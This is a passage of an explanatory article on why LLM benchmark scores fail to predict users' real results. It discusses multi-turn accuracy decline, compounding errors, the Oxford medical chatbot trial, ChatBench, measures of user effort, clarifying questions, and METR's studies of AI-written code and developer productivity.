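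The test used conversations of 100 turns about a changing situation, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each message reported events and asked a question, and a program calculated the correct answer. The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, had 30 conversations each. All three started with an accuracy of about 0.6 and were at about 0.1 after turn 20. For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also had several replies generated to each message and compared them:

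| Measure for GPT-4o-mini | Early in the conversation | Late in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: how similar the reasoning is across replies to the same message | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency: how often those replies reach the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: how rarely one step of the reasoning contradicts the next | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Suppose a warehouse holds 60 crates and receives 40 more, but the model overlooks the delivery and reports 60. In the next message, the user says 10 crates have left. If the model starts from its last figure, it will subtract correctly and answer 50, when the right answer is 90. Three replies to the same message will probably all start from 60, use similar wording and agree on 50. The model would score very well on stability, consistency and coherence because these metrics compare its words only with each other, not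 with the actual number of crates.

Consistency eventually fell, but between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved. A monitor that raises an alarm when style or consistency becomes less stable would therefore not have detected the drop in accuracy during those turns.

Timing also made the decline hard to detect, because an automatic alarm needs a normal period for comparison and here accuracy began to fall almost at once. A single conversation also contains little evidence. Şenol calculates that accuracy would have to fall about 24 points from 80% for even a monitor supplied with the right answers, averaging over 20 turns, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Pooling six conversations would reduce the required fall to about 10 points.

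Harder questions did not cause the collapse. In another version of the test, the model received only the new message and a correct summary of the current situation, written by a program. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy after turn 20 was 0.65 with the summary and 0.09 with the full transcript. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, the three models scored 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary and 0.10 to 0.14 without it. The summary shortened the text, removed the model's earlier mistakes and supplied the right figures, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered most.

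There is little reason to expect the same collapse from the best models of late 2026. The three models tested are old or small, and Şenol left out a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, because even the harder questions were too easy for it. The monitors' weakness will probably last longer, because any measure that only compares a model's replies with each other will miss a mistake the replies share.

### Small errors over many steps

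If a task has *n* steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability $p^n$. For ten steps at 95% each, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

Models can also notice and repair their errors, as Claude often did during Anthropic's server faults. If the model repairs a share *r* of its errors before they affect the next step, the probability becomes

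$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If a model makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs four in five of those errors, only 1% of steps end in a lasting error, and a ten-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

| Right at first attempt, per step | Errors repaired | Success on a ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 60% |
| 93% | None | 48% |
| 95% | 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 78% |

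A fall of two points per step, which many benchmarks are too small to detect, lowers success on the whole task by 11 points. The last two rows show a more troubling case, in which an update leaves the model just as accurate at the first attempt but worse at repairing its errors. A single-reply test will show no change, but success on the ten-step task falls from 90% to 78%.

Independence means the chance of an error at one step doesn't depend on whether earlier steps went well. Errors are not independent when one misunderstanding affects the whole task. Suppose the model misreads 5% of tasks and gets every step wrong in those tasks, but makes no errors in the others. It is still right on 95% of steps, but it completes 95% of tasks instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent.

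Errors are also not independent when earlier ones make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by inserting false answers into transcripts in which models kept a running total over many turns. Models made mistakes at turn 100 more often when the transcript contained more false answers, and larger models were no less susceptible. This effect matters most when a model could otherwise have recovered from its earlier errors.

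Qwen3 models that reasoned before replying were not affected, and their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. But o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models in the original study by Laban and colleagues, did about as badly in conversation as the other models. Reasoning may keep a model from repeating its past errors but not from guessing at requirements it hasn't yet received.

Errors can accumulate even without a transcript if they remain in the document the model is working on. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and program code. After each edit, the model was told to reverse it, so a perfect model would have restored the original. Every edit was made in a new session. GPT-5.4's documents scored 94.3% for similarity to the original after the first pair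 of edits (an edit and its reversal) and 71.5% after the tenth. If every pair had done as much proportional damage as the first, the score would have fallen to 56%. Later pairs did less damage on average, perhaps because the parts that are easiest to damage go first.

Scores on a short test were a poor guide to performance on long tasks. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, an open model, were almost level after the first pair of edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%. After ten pairs, GPT-5 scored 48.3% and Kimi 64.1%. Anyone who replaced Kimi with GPT-5 based on the first result would have given users with long tasks a much worse tool. The short test also understated the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The score after one pair rose by only 2.8 points, while the score after ten pairs rose by 23.2.

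## Why correct model answers do not always become correct user decisions

A model can give the right answer and still leave the user with the wrong result. In the bookkeeper's second turn, the assistant offered three formulas, one of which was correct, and she tried one of the other two.

A user and a model reach a decision together in several steps. The user describes the problem, the model may ask for missing details, the model offers one or more answers, the user picks one, and then the user acts on it. Let *q* be the chance that the correct answer comes up in the conversation, *a* the chance that the user adopts it when it does, and *b* the chance that the user gets there anyway when it doesn't. The user's success rate is then

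$$J = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

A benchmark measures something like *q* for a perfectly described problem. It doesn't measure *a* or *b*, which can vary a lot while the model stays the same. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. What they saw along with the model's answer varied:

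| Shown with the model's answer | Users agreed when the model was right (*a*) | Users were right when the model was wrong (*b*) | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The last row is 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725. Users with an LLM's explanation did 12.5 points better than the model alone, and users with no explanation did 11.5 points worse. The model's benchmark accuracy would have been 60% in every row.

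### The Oxford trial

The LSAT users received the model's advice without having to ask for it. In the Oxford trial (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), users had to describe the problem themselves.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people falling ill in everyday life, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

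The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to four groups. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web), without knowing which model they had. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

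The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, 60 times per scenario, and asked it the same two questions:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to users | Chose the best course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users' responses were correct, about 47% of the control group's would be. The four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with 43% of choices correct overall, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

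The models outscored their users by at least 60 points on naming conditions but by only about 12 on choosing what to do. The scoring may explain part of the larger gap. A list counted as correct if any condition on it matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action matters more to a patient, and the models were far from reliable on it, so a user who followed their advice exactly would still often have been wrong. Llama 3's lead over its users on that question was small enough to be due to chance. A review of earlier studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that LLMs alone made the right decision about seeking care 58% to 76% of the time, and laypeople alone 47% to 62%.

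### Where the right condition got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full scenario and 65.7% of the time in conversations with users, but at most 34.5% of those users' final answers included one. So roughly half of the loss happened before users had a correct suggestion to choose, and the rest happened afterwards.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

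Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, although the researchers present the case as the model responding inconsistently to similar messages. The first conversation may have gone wrong because the user left out this crucial detail and the model didn't ask about it.

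The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on one unimportant term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation with a participant in the UK, the model recommended calling a partial American phone number and also the Australian emergency number.

When a model suggested a correct condition, at most about half of users included it in their answer (34.5 divided by 65.7 for GPT-4o, and less for Command R+). The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Two users explained their choice by treating the model as a person, one of them because "the AI seemed pretty confident".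 Some users did catch mistakes, including one with the kidney stone scenario who corrected Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

### Exam scores and simulated patients as predictors

Models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to their users' results. The Oxford researchers took 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the questions about that condition with its users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

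The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient in 300 conversations with instructions to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms. These simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

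The simulated patients barely showed which scenarios give real people trouble, which a simulator could do even if its accuracy were always 20 points too high. When their accuracy on the course of action was ten points higher, real participants' accuracy was only two to three points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, so a somewhat stronger relationship is possible. A simulator trained on real conversations may also do better, since *ChatBench* reports large gains from such training.

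### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

The doctors in the Oxford trial had to decide what counted as a correct answer. Chang and colleagues avoided this by using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Their 650 participants each answered some questions alone and then others with help from either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Some had to try each question themselves before opening the chat, and others went straight to it. Participants couldn't copy and paste the question, so they typed their own version. For comparison, the researchers gave each model each complete question 50 times and let it answer in its own words.

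These results are for participants who went straight to the chat. The two columns for people alone differ because different people used each model.

| Subject | People alone | With GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | People alone | With Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 92% | 99% | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 70% | 85% | 45% | 62% | 64% |
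| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% | 40% | 46% | 41% |
| Physics | 55% | 84% | 97% | 46% | 67% | 62% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% | 79% | 72% | 49% |

GPT-4o greatly helped people in mathematics and physics, but they still scored 7 to 21 points below the model alone. With Llama, people roughly matched the model in those subjects and beat it by 23 points on the moral scenarios. People alone scored 79% on those scenarios, so they might have done even better without Llama, although that difference could be due to chance.

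Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 25 points. When users worked with the models, the gap shrank to nine points, or five if the users had tried the question first. A company that replaced Llama with GPT-4o because of the benchmark would have given its users much less improvement than it expected. Users can also reduce the effect of a decline in model accuracy if they catch some of the additional mistakes.

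Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user asks more or less the original question, the model answers it and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts but that users got wrong with its help. In 36% of these conversations, the model gave the right answer but the user submitted something else. In 43% it never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Users had often asked a related but different question or left out information needed to solve the problem. Most of the loss therefore occurred before users chose an answer, whereas in the Oxford trial users' choices accounted for about half of the loss.

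The ban on copying probably made these errors more common than they would be for someone who could copy the question from their screen. The ban is more realistic for people whose problem isn't written down, like the symptoms participants in the Oxford trial were supposed to have.

Participants who had already tried a question corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chat, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates question difficulty from people's ability. It estimates that Llama raised accuracy by 16 points and GPT-4o by 24. It also reports that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which seems to contradict the table.

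The disagreement comes from how each study tested the model alone. Riedl and Weidmann give GPT-4o's own accuracy as 71%, which matches its average in *ChatBench* when it had to reply with a single letter. When it could write out its answer, it averaged 87%, weighted by the number of questions in each subject. People using GPT-4o averaged 78% by the same weighting, which is higher than the single-letter score but lower than the written-out score. The written-out score is the fairer comparison because the model also wrote out its replies to users.

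They also found that the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with a model. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the model had and what it still needed got better replies, but they were no better at solving problems alone. So the success rate of a product's users can fall because new users are worse at asking, even if the model and its benchmark scores stay the same.

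### When a better model makes people less careful

When a model is already better than a person at a task, the two together can be less accurate than the model alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Most of the experiments used older systems that classify cases, and results varied widely, so these averages are at best a rough guide to conversations with LLMs.

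It also describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and chose worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Someone who tested only the two AI systems would have picked the one that led to worse decisions. People can also trust an AI's answer when it is wrong. Radiologists who were right about 80% of the time fell to between 20% and 45% when what they believed to be an AI gave them a wrong reading.

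In theory, even careful users can also reach wrong decisions. A person and a model judging the same symptoms rely partly on the same evidence, so a person who treats the model's agreement as independent confirmation counts that evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) proves that someone who combined the evidence perfectly would do at least as well as either the person or the model alone. When people combine it imperfectly, a more capable model can make the pair less accurate.

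### Old models, invented patients and low stakes

The Oxford participants used their models between August and October 2024, about 16 months before the results appeared, and all three models are now far behind the best. But better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, because the models already named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when they had the full scenario. To help users more, newer models would have to ask better questions or present their answers more clearly. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound and leave open whether better models would help users.

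Some later results are much more encouraging. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with an LLM named the correct diagnosis as most likely 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students probably know which findings to report and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, so they may avoid both problems the Oxford participants had.

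Knowledge doesn't guarantee a benefit, however. In an earlier trial that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also covers, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both approaches improved on conventional resources, but neither was shown to be better than the AI alone.

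The same pattern appears outside medicine with stronger models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for biology problems that could take hours. These novices were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, which is strong evidence that LLMs can help ordinary users. But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer.

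A second objection to the Oxford trial is that participants read about symptoms they didn't have, so they may have left out things that someone in pain would have mentioned. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with real symptoms. Through the Fitbit app, the study randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of a medical assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chat products do. The other four were instructed to keep asking for information, using either a list of standard medical questions or questions the model came up with itself.

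Breda and colleagues counted a conversation as correct if one of the assistant's five suggested diagnoses matched what a healthcare provider had told the participant. The versions that asked for more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Whether the questions came from a standard list or from the model made no clear difference. The higher accuracy supports the Oxford researchers' explanation that models fail partly because users don't tell them enough. It also shows that a company can fix some of the problem by changing the model's instructions, without a better model.

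The study scored only the assistant's list, so it did not test the later steps, in which people draw conclusions and act on them. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and their reports may contain errors. ChatGPT Health, a newer product released in January 2026, also had trouble at the first step. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 cases written by clinicians, in which the product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, messages that played down the symptoms were more likely to get less urgent advice. No real users took part, but people often play down their symptoms.

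The third objection is that participants had no stake in the result. The Oxford researchers paid each person £2.25 regardless of the answer, and nobody's health depended on it. Low effort would lower everyone's score, but it doesn't easily explain why people with a model named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, who were paid the same and also had no symptoms. Low effort could explain the gap if chatting with the model made it easier to give up early.

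Chang and colleagues ran one pilot study without a bonus and another that paid ten cents per correct answer. Accuracy in mathematics was only about three points higher with the bonus. But ten cents doesn't affect people the way fear of a brain haemorrhage does, and a frightened person might check the advice more carefully or follow it without thinking.

### How the same losses could produce a decline

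These studies show high scores alongside poor outcomes at a single point in time. They don't show a decline over time, but they identify factors that could get worse without affecting the score.

Suppose the old and new versions of a model both name the right condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario. The old version asks several questions, and the right condition comes up in 80% of its conversations. Users accept the condition 60% of the time when it comes up and still identify it 20% of the time when it doesn't, so their success rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 52%.

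To save users time, the new version asks fewer questions, so the right condition comes up in only 70% of conversations and the success rate falls to 48%. If the new version also lists six conditions instead of two, and users then choose the right one only half the time, the success rate falls to 41%. The model still scores 95% on the benchmark, which supplies every symptom and accepts any list that includes the right condition.

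The same changes in reverse would raise the users' success rate from 41% to 52%, and the benchmark score would not reflect that either. Companies have had two years since the Oxford data to make their models ask better questions, so people who use them for medical advice may well now do better than the study's participants did.

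## The effort of reaching a correct result

A user who gets the right answer may have spent a minute on it or an hour. The bookkeeper ended up with a working formula, so her session counts as a success under a measure of final results, just as it would have if the first reply had worked. Her user effort, meaning what she put in to reach an acceptable result, was twenty minutes.

Researchers can seldom observe effort directly, so they infer it from logs, timings or users' own reports. Each measure can pick up something else instead:

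| Part of the effort | Common measure | What else can raise the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number of turns | Interest in the subject, or a task with several stages |
| Rewording | Length of the user's messages | A new requirement |
| Waiting | Time until the reply is complete | Nothing, but the user may be doing other work meanwhile |
| Reading | Length of the replies | Text that the user skips |
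| Checking | Time between a reply and the user's next action | A phone call |
| Correcting | Edits to the result | A change of taste |
| Giving up | Sessions that end without a sign of acceptance | A user who copied the answer and left |

Giving up distorts the other measures of effort by lowering them. If the bookkeeper had quit after the second turn, her session would have had fewer turns, shorter messages and no checking. Average effort therefore means little without the share of users who got what they needed.

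Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, combine three of the measures into one number. They count the user's turns, the tokens the user writes and the tokens the model shows the user, and divide each count by a fixed maximum. If *t*, *u* and *m* are the resulting shares, the cost of a conversation is

$$w_t\,t+w_u\,u+w_m\,m$$

The three weights add up to 1, and text beyond the maximum length doesn't increase the total further. Zeng and colleagues used this formula in training a small model, which also learned to predict the user's reply to a draft and revise the draft before showing it. Learning to predict replies cut the number of user replies by 8% on programming tasks and 17% on writing tasks, and also improved the results. However, another language model played the user, and the formula covers only what happens in the chat, so it doesn't count the bookkeeper's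 work comparing a dozen prices with the list by hand.

### Two systems with nearly the same final success

Suppose system A gives a correct reply 80% of the time and its users try at most twice. System B gives a correct reply 50% of the time, but its users are more patient and try up to five times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and users make at most *k* attempts, then

$$\text{final success}=1-(1-p)^k\qquad\qquad\text{average attempts}=\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}$$

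Suppose also that each attempt takes five minutes, one to write the request and wait for the reply and four to check it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 80% | 50% |
| Most attempts a user makes | 2 | 5 |
| Final success | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| Average attempts per task | 1.20 | 1.94 |
| Average time per task | 6.0 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Final success if users miss a fifth of the wrong replies | 92.8% | 82.5% |

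A company that measured only whether users finished their tasks would slightly prefer B, although B takes over 60% more of their time. One in 16 of B's users needs a fifth attempt and spends 25 minutes.

The last row drops the assumption that users catch every wrong reply. B's users see more wrong replies, so they have more chances to accept one. Users who accept a wrong reply stop trying sooner, which lowers the average number of attempts from 1.94 to 1.65. Someone who looked only at this average would think careless checking had made B easier to use.

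A benchmark that marks single replies would show that A is better than B, but it would not show a change in checking time. If an update left A correct 80% of the time but made each reply take eight minutes to check instead of four, the average task would take 10.8 minutes instead of 6. The benchmark score and the final success rate would stay the same. Longer explanations or larger rewrites of a user's code could have this effect.

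The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, so that a failure doesn't change the chance of success next time. At the opposite extreme, B might always succeed on half the tasks and never on the other half. It would still be right on 50% of first attempts, but retries wouldn't raise its final success rate above 50%. Users would make three attempts on average, most of them on tasks B could never complete. Real systems are somewhere in between. The next reply can be worse because a wrong one is still in the conversation, or better because the user explained what was wrong.

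### What a clarifying question costs

Asking the user for more information made a medical assistant more accurate in the Fitbit study, but each question takes time to read and answer. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, measure this trade-off with a benchmark called RegretBench. Each item is a request with several possible meanings, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. The model can ask questions for up to five turns before it settles on a meaning. Its score for the conversation is

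$$\text{score}=\text{success}-\text{token cost}-\text{penalties}$$

Success is 1 for the right meaning and 0 for a wrong one. The token cost rises with the amount the model writes. The penalties apply to events such as a question that doesn't help tell the meanings apart, or one that comes after the user's meaning is already clear. These are the averages for four models on factual questions:

| Model | Right meaning | Turns | Token cost | Penalties | Score |
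|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 79.9% | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout find the right meaning equally often, but Scout's users take 79% more turns. A company that replaced GPT 4.1 with Scout would see no change in accuracy.

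Gemini 3.1 Pro is right more often than GPT 4.1, but conversations with GPT 4.1 use fewer tokens. Their scores are the same only because of how heavily the benchmark penalizes each token. For a question about a medicine, most people would gladly answer an extra question to get Gemini's accuracy. Tokens are also a crude measure of a user's effort. "Which edition do you have?" is short, but the user may have to find the book and check.

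Users can need more effort to reach a correct result even when the model stays the same. When Ta and colleagues replaced a cooperative simulated user with one who gave contradictory answers, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate fell only from 77.5% to 76.9%, but its conversations grew from 1.63 turns to 2.47. The same pattern could appear in a product that attracts users who have more trouble saying what they want, although simulated users only roughly reflect how real people answer.

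Zeng and colleagues found that encouraging their model to ask more questions lowered its results in mathematics, programming and writing. How much questions help presumably depends on how much the user knows that the model doesn't. A patient can say where it hurts, for example, but someone with a mathematics problem may have nothing to add.

### Good results that arrive too late

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, propose judging a system by how the value of the joint result grows as the user puts in more effort. They call this collaborative effort scaling. If $V_{i,k}$ is the quality of the result on task *i* after round *k*, three averages over the *N* tasks describe the growth:

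$$\text{utility}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_k V_{i,k}$$

$$\text{refinement gain}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(\max_k V_{i,k}-V_{i,\text{first draft}}\right)$$

$$\text{usability drop}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(V_{i,\text{quit}}-V_{i,\text{end}}\right)$$

Utility is the best result a user with unlimited patience could get. A frustrated user would quit after too many rounds without progress, and the usability drop compares the result at that point with the result at the end of the full conversation.

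Shen and colleagues tried this on travel planning. GPT-4o played a traveller with preferences the system had to find out, and rated progress each round. A language model scored the plans from 0 to 1 for common sense and for meeting the traveller's requirements. Plans improved for about five rounds and then levelled off, whichever model wrote them.

They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without a separate step for deciding whether to consult the traveller. The best plans scored almost the same, 0.680 without the step and 0.681 with it, but adding the step increased the usability drop from 20.6% to 34.9%. A traveller who quit in frustration would have had a plan scoring about 0.53 without the step and 0.43 with it. The same model planning alone scored 0.617, so impatient travellers would have had a better plan if they hadn't taken part.

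Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because a plan scores zero until there is a first draft, and the extra step delayed that draft. A zero seems fair when a traveller leaves with nothing, but it makes the drop depend heavily on how patient travellers are assumed to be. The experiment also counts every round as the same amount of effort, whether the traveller reads one line or a whole itinerary.

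### Replies that are hard to follow

Counting rounds doesn't measure the work of keeping track of a conversation. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this work in 34 financial professionals who used GPT-4o to value a company. They distinguish intrinsic load, the mental work the task requires, from extraneous load, the work that comes from how the information is presented. If an analyst asks which discount rate to use and the reply also brings up taxes and revenue growth, the analyst has to sort out what matters now.

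They estimated both kinds of load from the transcripts, using software that measured, among other things, how a message moved between parts of the task and how well it fitted with what came before. They then compared these estimates with the quality of each professional's work on each part of the valuation, in 1,178 observations. Work was better where the professionals used more of the model's content and worse where extraneous load was higher. The link with extraneous load was about three times as strong as the link with intrinsic load. The strongest predictor of worse work was the model switching to a different part of the task unprompted. Less experienced professionals lost more from extraneous load but also gained more from the model's content.

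Every figure in a cluttered reply may be correct, so a benchmark that checks for the right figure would give the reply full marks. A model that started adding more unrequested information could therefore make its users' work worse without lowering its benchmark score.

The study can't establish that clutter was the cause, because it did not vary clutter at random. Someone who is already struggling may write muddled requests, and Lepine and colleagues found that such requests tended to get slightly more muddled replies. They also estimated "load" from text rather than measuring how hard the professionals were thinking. They decided against questionnaires because stopping people every few minutes would have disrupted the work, and because a questionnaire can't separate the load in the user's messages from the load in the model's.

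### Long conversations that go well

The ChatGPT conversations that Ojewale and colleagues collected from students include each student's own verdict, which makes it possible to check whether follow-up messages are a sign of trouble. Students reported failure in 30.0% of the conversations with a follow-up and 12.0% of those without one. But this also means that 70% of the conversations with a follow-up succeeded. The kind of task made a large difference:

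| Kind of request | Conversations | With a follow-up | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 25 | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| Writing and editing | 26 | 69.2% | 26.9% |
| Planning and advice | 26 | 69.2% | 11.5% |
| Brainstorming | 13 | 30.8% | 15.4% |

Students followed up equally often on writing and on planning, but seven of the 26 writing conversations failed, compared with three of the 26 planning conversations. That difference could easily be chance. Still, a company that treated each follow-up as a failure would count 18 failures for each kind of conversation. If its users moved from brainstorming to planning, it would see a steep rise in follow-ups and might conclude that the model had become worse.

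Conversation length is no more reliable. One student sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and called the replies helpful, but noted that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate. The transcript looked like a productive session. Another student stopped after a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting", so that conversation was shorter than if the student had persisted. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that turn counts are misleading unless read alongside the user's own judgement of the outcome.

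Some effort also benefits users. Shen and colleagues describe a student who gets step-by-step homework answers, finishes quickly and then does badly on the next test. A longer conversation with more questions could have been better for that student. Signs of annoyance in users' messages can help distinguish users who are struggling from those who are interested, but these signs also have problems as a measure.

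### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

The work left after a "correct" answer is easier to see in programming, because software projects have maintainers who decide whether to accept a change. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written them.

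Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code.

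Gains on the benchmark did not always match the maintainers' judgments of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more changes from Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet. On many of the tasks that moved from failing to passing, they still considered the code too poor to accept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its code was better, so the benchmark understated the improvement.

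The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't have produced acceptable code. Rejected changes leave users with unfinished work, because someone has to read the code, explain what is wrong and check the next version. METR did not measure how long this would take, but it may often be quick, since the original human changes averaged only about 17 lines. METR also counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. This is slightly unfair to the models, since OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, but an adjustment based on a small sample of failed changes made little difference.

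The extra work can fall on someone other than the person who used the AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of programming work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, programmers produced more code, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms' output of finished software rose by less than their programmers' output of code. A survey of the programmers alone could have found that they were very happy with the tools and missed the added work for reviewers.

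### Developers' time and their own estimates of it

Asking people how much time a tool saves them is the easiest way to measure effort, but a trial by METR shows how wrong their answers can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

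Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

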